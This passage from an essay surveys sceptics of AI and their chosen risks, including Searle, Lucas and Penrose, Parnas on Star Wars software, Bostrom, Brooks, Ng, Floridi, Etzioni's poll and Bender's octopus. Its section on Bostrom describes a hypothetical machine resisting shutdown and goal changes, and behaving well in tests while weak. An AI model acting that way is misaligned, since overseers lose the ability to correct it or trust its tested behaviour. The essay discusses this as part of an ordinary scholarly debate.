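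Searle also wrote that Deep Blue did not literally play chess against Kasparov, because it was not conscious of anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). The reply describes a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would care about how good Deep Blue's moves were rather than whether they counted as chess. The reply also cites a real case of harm without malice, in which faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital in 2012 made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million.

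The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explained how a machine that is very good at making decisions could cause such harm. A system that optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, because its objective does not penalise this. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible for them, as in the simple case of Wiener's bottle factory.

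Searle's argument does count against the idea that computers will come to hate us, as they do in films. But Bostrom hadn't claimed this, and according to MIRI he had written in a footnote that "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Searle also accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, by the philosopher Peter Levine, takes him to mean that computers, like any other tool, are dangerous only if people misuse them. That reading leaves out the Knight Capital case, where nobody misused the software and it had no motives of its own.

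Other readers of the review agreed with Searle about minds but disagreed with him about what to worry about. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher whose book Searle had criticised in the same review, wrote that digital systems cannot think or know anything, but that the pressing problem was what our surroundings increasingly enable them to achieve. In The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Ned O'Gorman granted that computers have no psychological reality, but argued that the greater danger, already present, was that people treat computers as if they believed and wanted things. O'Gorman's concern is close to Weizenbaum's worry about his secretary, and it follows more naturally from Searle's view than Searle's own reassurance does.

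Consciousness still matters to one moral question. If a machine can feel, people have to consider its welfare, as MIRI notes. If Searle's argument is right, it is a reason not to worry that a program might suffer, but it doesn't show that the program won't harm people.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

J. R. Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, claimed in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) to have found something that a computer couldn't do. He based his case on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), so it was most prominent in the 1990s.

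Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both are exact enough that a clerk could apply them without understanding them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove some true statements about numbers.

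Gödel showed how to build, out of ordinary arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "This system contains no proof of this statement." If the system did contain a proof of it, the system could also prove that this proof exists, and so would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of the statement. Since that is what the statement means, the statement is true. Philosophers call it the system's Gödel sentence.

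Lucas's argument has these steps:

1. A machine has a definite set of rules and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical truths it can produce correspond to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it can't produce the Gödel sentence of that system as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So a human mind can do something that this machine cannot.
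5. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes.
6. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Lucas pointed out that adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, and that a machine with a rule for adding such sentences indefinitely would have one too. Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and that a single difference would show that they are not the same.

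Most critics attack the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, which may be impossible for a very complicated system. Gödel's second theorem strengthens this objection to Lucas, because it shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are machines, they cannot prove theirs.

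The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people make mistakes but don't adopt contradictions as a policy. He noted that in ordinary logic a contradiction lets you prove anything, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves take something back. This is true, but it doesn't show that people are consistent. Lucas himself mentioned that the common-sense idea of a set turned out to contain a contradiction. People had reasoned with it without concluding that everything was true.

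A machine can be fallible in the same way. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that would adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that such a machine would still follow rules, so one could find a Gödel sentence for those rules too. But a computer can follow the rules that govern its circuits exactly and still print a false sentence about arithmetic. Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can prove if it never contradicts itself, and people do contradict themselves.

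The philosopher C. H. Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas*, called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives Whiteley's counterexample, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence seems to be true. Everyone else can say so without contradiction, but that doesn't show that they have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

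Penrose's 1994 version tries to avoid these problems by having the reasoner start from the assumption that he is a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers, sets it out in roughly this way:

1. Suppose that some formal system, F, captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
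3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But if I am F, then F′ can prove whatever I can work out on that assumption, including the sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Chalmers thought the second step was the weakest, and argued that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, Penrose's contradiction has no bearing on whether he is a machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only their "unassailable" conclusions need to be sound. McDermott found this too vague, and it is hard to see how anyone could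 tell in advance which conclusions are unassailable, since Kempe's proof presumably looked safe until Heawood found the mistake.

Penrose later claimed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and that science won't explain consciousness without a revolution in physics. Critics doubted that quantum effects could influence nerve cells in a warm brain. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously from his theorem that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

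Even if Lucas was right, very little would follow about risk. He said that machines might one day do better than people in nearly all respects, and he called the question they couldn't answer "niggling, even trivial". Such a machine could still count as general AI on many definitions. It could write software, design a virus or run a company, because none of these tasks requires it to assert its own Gödel sentence. Penrose's version might matter more if the missing ability were necessary for scientific discovery in general. But engineers would then have a reason to build devices that use the new physics, and his argument wouldn't apply to those.

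Lucas briefly acknowledged that a sufficiently complex machine might stop being predictable and docile, and "begin to have a mind of its own". He said that it would then no longer count as a machine, because one could not explain it as the sum of its parts. This definition protects his thesis, but a safety researcher would still want to know what the system was going to do. Lucas was interested instead in whether people have free will, and he thought he had removed the most powerful argument against it.

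### Parnas and the shield that nobody could test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars. Its planners wanted a network of sensors and weapons, controlled by computers, that would detect a missile attack, tell warheads from decoys and shoot the warheads down. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on programs for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined the official panel on the system's software but resigned on 28 June 1985.

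Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter and then published them in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had no general objection to weapons and went on advising the Navy. He told The New York Times (1985) that scientists and engineers had a duty to say that they had "no technological magic" of the kind Reagan wanted.

Parnas first explained why software is less reliable than most other engineered products. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and also holds twenty will hold fifteen, because small changes in the load produce small changes in the structure. Software moves between an enormous number of separate states, and a small change in the input can produce a completely different result. Computer chips also have a great many states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Programs seldom contain such repetition, so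 engineers can test only a small fraction of what a large program might do.

In practice, he wrote, programmers make software reliable by trial and error. They spend at least as long testing a program as writing it, and their managers release it when new errors turn up slowly enough. Users then find more errors. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

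Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test a missile defence system, and a real attack would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program. The designers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of the attack. They would also have to plan for the loss of some of their own computers, sensors and communication links. According to Parnas, engineers know how to build software that survives breakdowns only if the breakdowns are rare, independent of one another and predictable from experience, and if missing a deadline does no lasting harm. An enemy attack would violate all of these conditions. He concluded that no knowledgeable person would have much faith in such a system.

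Parnas then considered technologies that might help, including AI. Expert systems, the AI programs that many people were excited about at the time, followed rules of thumb that programmers had collected from human specialists. When a program failed on some case, the programmers added another rule. Parnas thought this made the software even harder to predict than ordinary software. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, which would leave programmers with no one to collect the rules from.

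A mathematical proof covers every case at once, which made it look more promising, but the programs Parnas had seen proved correct were all under 500 lines long. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a specification they could trust.

John McCarthy disagreed. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), he noted that no law of computer science makes it impossible to verify even the most complex programs. He was right, and researchers have since verified programs far larger than 500 lines, but his point doesn't address the problem of the specification. The Eastport Study Group, a group of experts from industry, government and universities appointed by the missile defence office, replied more directly. Its *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that the computing and the battle-management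 software were within reach. Herbert Lin had sided with Parnas in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985), and thought that reliable software for the job might be impossible.

Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty more years of research to change this. When the twenty years ended in 2005, the United States had no shield of the kind Reagan had described. This only weakly supports his prediction, because the lasers, sensors and rockets were also very difficult to build and the Soviet Union had collapsed by then. Unlike most sceptics, though, Parnas had named a specific system and given a date.

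Parnas's essays express much scepticism about AI, which he thought resembled intelligence about as much as artificial flowers resemble flowers, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. A general AI running the battle might have coped better with unfamiliar decoys, but the generals would still have had no realistic test of it before the war, and so no good grounds for confidence. Parnas feared that a government would trust the system anyway. A country that believes it is safe behind a shield may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and it would learn of its mistake during a nuclear attack. Bowyer (2002) describes a course module that uses Parnas's resignation to teach computing students about ethics.

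Parnas's scepticism led him to identify a risk because it concerned a job that people were about to give to a computer. Searle's scepticism led him to dismiss a risk, although the Chinese room argument does not show that computers are any less able to do harm. Lucas and Penrose argued for a limit on what computers can do, but that limit was so far from anything people feared that the two men had little reason to discuss danger. A belief that computers cannot do a job leads to a safety priority only if the researcher also asks whether somebody will give them the job anyway.

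## 2000 to 2016: superintelligence becomes a research subject

In 1965 Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave people far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

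Few researchers worked on that condition for the next 35 years. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the institute now called MIRI. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, but within a few years he decided that making it safe was the urgent problem. Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The field's professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term effects of AI, which met at Asilomar in California in 2009. That meeting helped to inspire Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the study's history.

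Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk voiced alarm about AI within months. Some AI researchers resented this. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) had to deny that they were "anti-AI" when they proposed a programme of safety research in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. He argues that we can infer very little about a machine's goals from its intelligence. A machine could plan brilliantly with the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, because skill at reaching goals doesn't give it any particular goal.

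Almost any goal, however, would give the machine reasons to stay switched on, stop people from changing its goal, improve itself and gather resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Even without any hostility, the paperclip maker would have reasons to act against people, because they might switch it off and it could use their land and metal.

Bostrom thinks engineers might not be able to correct a machine's bad goal once they noticed it, as they normally would. A machine that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of what it would do later. If it could also improve its own design quickly, it might soon be too powerful for anyone to stop. People would therefore have to get its goal right beforehand, and nobody knows how to write down a goal that stays acceptable however thoroughly a machine pursues it.

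Wiener had already used the example of a bottle factory to make the point about goals, but his machine, unlike Bostrom's, had no reason to stop its owner from switching it off.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence will arrive. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he compares humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" who have little idea when it will go off. So a capability sceptic can't answer him just by saying that superintelligence isn't close, but has to say that it will never come, or that it is too far off for anyone to do anything useful about it yet.

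### Brooks and Ng: centuries away

Searle based his argument in his review of the book on the claim that machines have no real desires. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued mainly that machines with such desires were a long way off. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he called it a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that, with spectacular luck, thirty years of work might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

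Brooks pointed to the gap between what machines did and what they understood. A deep learning system (one that learns from examples using many-layered networks) could pick out cats in videos without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. A Roomba circles over a dirty patch until it detects little dirt in its airflow, but it doesn't know that people or houses exist. Brooks didn't expect faster chips to close the gap. Winged aircraft had flown for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and that took new mathematics as well as more computing.

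Brooks explicitly based his safety judgement on his claim about what AI could do. He called the worry "pure fear mongering" and an immense waste of time, and he named no other risk that deserved the attention instead. He wanted people to work on inventing better AI.

Brooks's own evidence counts against his confidence. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else and tended to predict that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. He concluded that everyone is guessing, which would make his own estimate of "centuries" a guess too. He also assumed that a dangerous machine would need evil intent and dexterous hands, but Bostrom's machine needs neither if it can persuade or pay people to do things for it.

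Brooks (2015) warned in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* that when a person does something well, we can usually guess what else that person can do, but we go wrong when we make the same guess about a machine.

In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, says of the warnings from Musk and Hawking, "I don't see any realistic path from the stuff we work on today". Ng became famous for a comparison he first made in 2015. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he says that worrying about evil superintelligence today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet".

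Ng put unemployment first. By 2017 he was complaining that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash the much more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). He thought sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it came at all. He gave the limits of AI as his reason for ignoring killer robots, but those limits can't explain his worry about jobs, which depends on AI being good enough to compete with workers.

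The Mars comparison assumes that the danger would build up slowly and visibly, as overpopulation does, and that the settlers could deal with it when it came. Bostrom's argument is about a danger people might be unable to correct once it arrived. Stuart Russell later suggested a different comparison, a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

### Floridi and the Stanford panel: implausible, or probably impossible

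In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (May 2016), Luciano Floridi sought a position between believers in superintelligence, whom he called Singularitarians, and "AItheists" such as Searle, who in his view thought that computers raised no problems worth discussing. He wrote, "True AI is not logically impossible, but it is utterly implausible." His main reason was that nobody had any idea how to engineer it, partly because we understand our own brains so poorly, so he said we should not lose sleep over it.

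Floridi had made the same case at greater length a year earlier, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He accepted that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said the same would be true if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did. He answered people who extrapolated from the growth of computing power with a joke from The Economist, which had calculated from the growth of farmed turkeys that they would be as big as humans in 150 years. He also bet a plate of aubergine, which he hates, that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, by July 2018, and none did.

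Floridi's foremost concern was that people would misuse the technology they already had, harming most of humanity. As an example of the real state of AI, he cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours in March 2016 because Twitter users had taught it to praise Hitler. He also wanted the best technology used against poverty, war and environmental disasters, and he thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from these evils. His view of what AI could become was his stated reason for dismissing the risk from superintelligence. His concern about misuse was based instead on what digital technology was already doing to people's lives.

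The step from "we have no idea how to build it" to "utterly implausible" is weak because engineers can build things they don't understand if they have a procedure that finds a working design. Deep learning is such a procedure. Floridi also appealed to mathematical problems that no algorithm can solve, but, as with Lucas's argument, nobody has shown that people can solve them or that a dangerous machine would need to.

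The first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study (AI100) followed in September 2016. A panel of experts assesses the state of AI for the study every five years, and Brooks was one of the report's 17 authors. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) dismisses frightening portrayals of AI as fiction and states that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The risks it takes seriously include lost privacy, lost jobs, biased policing and the unjustified monitoring of innocent people. In AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, the panel recommended that governments remove obstacles to research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects.

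The panel set the films aside because it doubted their superhuman robots, but it didn't derive its own list of risks from that doubt. It had chosen to describe life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and a panel with that scope could have picked jobs and privacy even if every member had expected superintelligence in 2050.

Among the people most worried about AI, Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, both objected to the report's phrase "probably impossible". In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell was surprised that AI researchers themselves would call superintelligent AI impossible. In an article that the website gotcha! reposted, he agreed that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind but wondered whether the panel was too optimistic overall.

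Ten years later, the study's third panel wrote very differently. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the panel's conclusions included that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that few people had predicted where AI would be even five years ahead. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel also found that scaling was running short of good data and that the computing for the best models cost too much.

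A White House report from October 2016, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), took a middle course. It said that fears of superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy". It recommended dealing with present problems of security, privacy and safety as the best way to prepare for more speculative ones, while also funding longer-term research.

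### Etzioni's poll and the argument from lead time

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and also sat on the Stanford panel, wanted to know what experts thought of Bostrom's claims. In March 2016 the AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 who replied, 41% of those asked:

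| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat, and that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Russell had himself ticked "more than 25 years" in the poll. Bostrom had written that an approaching breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book", and thought that experts in his own surveys gave too little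 weight to late dates.

Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about the threat from AI. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reports that leading researchers strongly expected human-level AI this century but found it very hard to say when it would arrive.

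Etzioni's question also did not measure how likely fellows thought superintelligence was within 25 years. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of it might be very worried but would still have ticked "more than 25", because a later date seemed more likely.

Dafoe and Russell's central objection was that a distant catastrophe can still call for work now, as climate change does. In general form:

*latest safe start = date of the danger − time needed to prepare*

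Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2066, fifty years after the poll. If making it safe takes twenty years, the work can wait until 2046, but if it takes sixty, it should have started in 2006. Two researchers who agree about the date can therefore disagree about whether to begin, because they differ on how hard the safety problem is. Since nobody knows the date, researchers need to estimate how likely the danger is to come before the preparations are finished. They could not use Etzioni's poll to do this for preparations longer than 25 years, because its answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000.

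The argument assumes that early work will be useful. Brooks or Ng could say that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works, just as nobody in 1850 could have written good rules for air traffic control. That is a serious objection to designing detailed safeguards for an unknown machine, but a weaker one to working on Wiener's problem of specifying what we want, which arises whatever the machine is made of. The argument is also only about when to start, and a few dozen researchers could have started early without conflicting with the White House's priorities.

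Waiting for warning signs, some of which Etzioni proposed in 2020, is reasonable if they will appear early enough. Etzioni was less dismissive of the distant future than his poll suggests. He told Inverse in 2016 that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. He also had a reason for calm that was unrelated to timing. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he objects that the popular fear rests on confusing intelligence with autonomy.

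The lead-time argument doesn't persuade anyone who puts the chance of superintelligence at zero. Floridi took this position in a later essay, *Ultraintelligent Machines*, where he wrote that current technology has "the intelligence of an abacus" and that adding zeros to zero still gives zero. But he had also written that machines were outperforming people at more and more tasks. If the danger Bostrom described comes from what machines can do, the relevant measure is their capability, which was above zero and rising.

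### AlphaGo and the forecasts for Go

Forecasts of when computers would beat people at Go were tested in the same month as Etzioni's poll. Go has roughly 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and it is much harder to write a rule that scores a position. After Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. By 2014 programs had improved a great deal, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best, told Wired that it might take ten more years. Bostrom's book also estimated about a decade if progress continued at the same rate.

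Less than two years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Lee had expected to lose one game at most. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng made his Mars comparison again at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March, the date of the first game.

Coulom and Bostrom had extrapolated from past progress in Go, but a new method made progress faster. AlphaGo's designers trained one network on 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. They trained another to estimate who was winning, and combined both with a search through possible moves. Bostrom was more alarmed about AI than almost anyone, yet he underestimated progress in Go as much as Coulom did, so sceptics aren't the only ones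 who make this error. Experts have also overestimated progress. Simon's prediction about chess was thirty years too early, and the Stanford panel expected self-driving transport to be commonplace "soon", but ten years later most cars still had drivers.

Etzioni thought AlphaGo provided little evidence about general AI, because it was a narrow system built for one game. The objection was fair, since AlphaGo couldn't play chess. *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an interview in Scientific American, also discusses tasks with much less data, such as a student's preparation for a school exam. As a better test, Etzioni proposed an eighth-grade science exam, which covers a range of topics and which AI programs then routinely failed. In 2019 a program from his institute correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on such an exam.

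## 2017 to 2022: critics of deep learning and the risks they chose

AlphaGo and today's language models are both deep learning systems. Such a system is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the right answer is a hidden word, usually the next one in a text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that kept improving as engineers gave it more text and more parameters. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

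Three prominent critics doubted that extending existing deep learning methods would produce general AI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, worried about biased and meaningless text and about who would bear the burden of producing it. Gary Marcus worried about unreliable machines and wanted governments to regulate them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thought the machines posed little danger but that restricting research could do considerable harm.

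### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. By form they meant the marks, sounds or bytes, and by meaning the link between those and something outside language, above all what the speaker is trying to get across. Their thought experiment goes like this:

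1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is superb at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well.
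4. A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it can reply that it's a great idea. A may be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself.
5. A writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has only some sticks, and that she needs a weapon. Now the octopus is stuck, because it can't connect the words to bears and sticks.

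Searle assumed that the answers from his Chinese room were perfect, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus eventually fails. As Guerzhoy (2024) summarises the argument in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, harder questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding was. This makes Bender and Koller's case much easier to test than Searle's.

They made two separate claims, one about meaning and one about performance. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes later papers for confusing the two and citing the claim about meaning as if it were a finding about how well particular models performed. One of those papers used the claim about meaning to motivate a new training technique, although the model would still have learned from form alone.

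Bender and Koller were partly responsible for this confusion. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the plea about the bear, and its replies were useless. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a problem they argued was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3 was already out when they presented the paper in July 2020, and it could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Current models also give sensible advice on using sticks against a bear.

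Current models also learn from images, people's ratings and the results of running code, so a defender can fairly say that they no longer learn from form alone. But that doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic, which came from text. A defender can also say that a model with the right answers still doesn't mean anything by them. That may be true, but it is Searle's position, which puts no limit on what a machine can do.

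Others disputed the claim about meaning itself. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that a language model could in principle master language much as a person does. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) turns the octopus story into a definition of understanding. Under this definition, anything understands language if it appears to an average interrogator to do so in an unrestricted conversation. Bender and Koller would presumably reject this definition, since they thought people see meaning where there is none.

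A more interesting reply concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words or pictures. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map the embeddings of language models onto those of vision models so precisely that a word retrieves the right visual concept. People still have to build the map, so this doesn't prove that the words refer to anything for the model. But it suggests that patterns in text preserve much more of the world's structure than the octopus thought experiment assumed.

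### Stochastic parrots

Bender then asked what would happen if people used such systems widely. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language according to how probably they combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Timnit Gebru was then a co-leader of Google's AI ethics team.

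The octopus paper supports their worries. Readers automatically form a picture of the writer and of what the writer wants to tell them, even if nobody meant anything by the text. If a model means nothing, its readers supply all the meaning, and no one is answerable for whether the text is true. Greater fluency makes this worse, because clumsy text puts readers on their guard. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

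The list of risks is longer than this argument needs, however:

| Risk | Evidence or example | Does it require that models lack understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and cost | An estimated 284 tonnes of CO₂ for one model and the automated search for its design, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person | No |
| Prejudice | Text from the internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, and models repeat its stereotypes | No |
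| Undocumented data | Data sets are too large for anyone to check afterwards | No |
| Misdirected research | Researchers chase test scores instead of language understanding | Yes |
| Misplaced trust | The mistranslated "good morning" | No, only fluent mistakes |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist and fill an extremist recruitment board with seemingly like-minded people | No |
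| Leaks of personal data | Larger models gave up private details from their training text more readily | No |

Most of these priorities would therefore still be justified even if Bender and Koller were wrong about meaning. The concern about misdirected research has held up worst. Bender and colleagues suspected that ever larger models were leading the field "down the garden path", but larger models produced most of the later progress in language technology. The carbon figure was also much too high. Engineers at Google later calculated that the design search had emitted about 3 tonnes. Concern about the industry's total use of electricity has held up better, because companies now train and run far larger models.

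The list doesn't include loss of control to a capable machine. People who thought that larger models came no closer to understanding had little reason to include it. But they ended with a broad warning that applications designed to mimic humans bring a risk of "extreme harms", and they wanted researchers to work out the consequences in advance.

### Marcus and the limits of pattern recognition

Marcus defined deep learning as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns" (quoted in *Solutions to problems with deep learning*, 2018). He set out its limits in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018) summarises most of them: these systems need too much data, transfer poorly to new problems, can't handle hierarchical structure, struggle with open-ended inference, are hard to inspect, make little use of prior knowledge and can't tell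 causes from correlations. Marcus also wrote that their answers often couldn't be fully trusted.

He wanted to keep deep learning, and his remedies included combining it with symbol manipulation (the explicit rules and logic of older AI) and using more unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data. Tsimenidis (2020) agreed in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* that success might have "intoxicated" researchers, who found looking for new applications more attractive than fixing the weaknesses.

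In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3 on everyday situations. In one, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it, then added, "You are now dead." Marcus took such answers as evidence that the model had no understanding of how the world works. In March 2022 he published an article titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

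Engineers have since overcome several of these limits. The same model can now translate, write software and answer questions about law, so transfer is no longer an obvious weakness. By July 2025 language models were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, and they have since gone well beyond that. They improved partly because training changed. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun explains that when the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a system can run or check it to grade itself. He also mentions systems that produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best.

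Marcus can claim some credit, because he had always wanted deep learning combined with symbols, and many systems now run code and use calculators. This vindicates him if these systems no longer count as the method he was criticising, and refutes him if they still do.

Models still invent facts, though less often, and still need vastly more text than a child hears. Nobody can fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer. Marcus was confident enough about the remaining limits to bet money on them.

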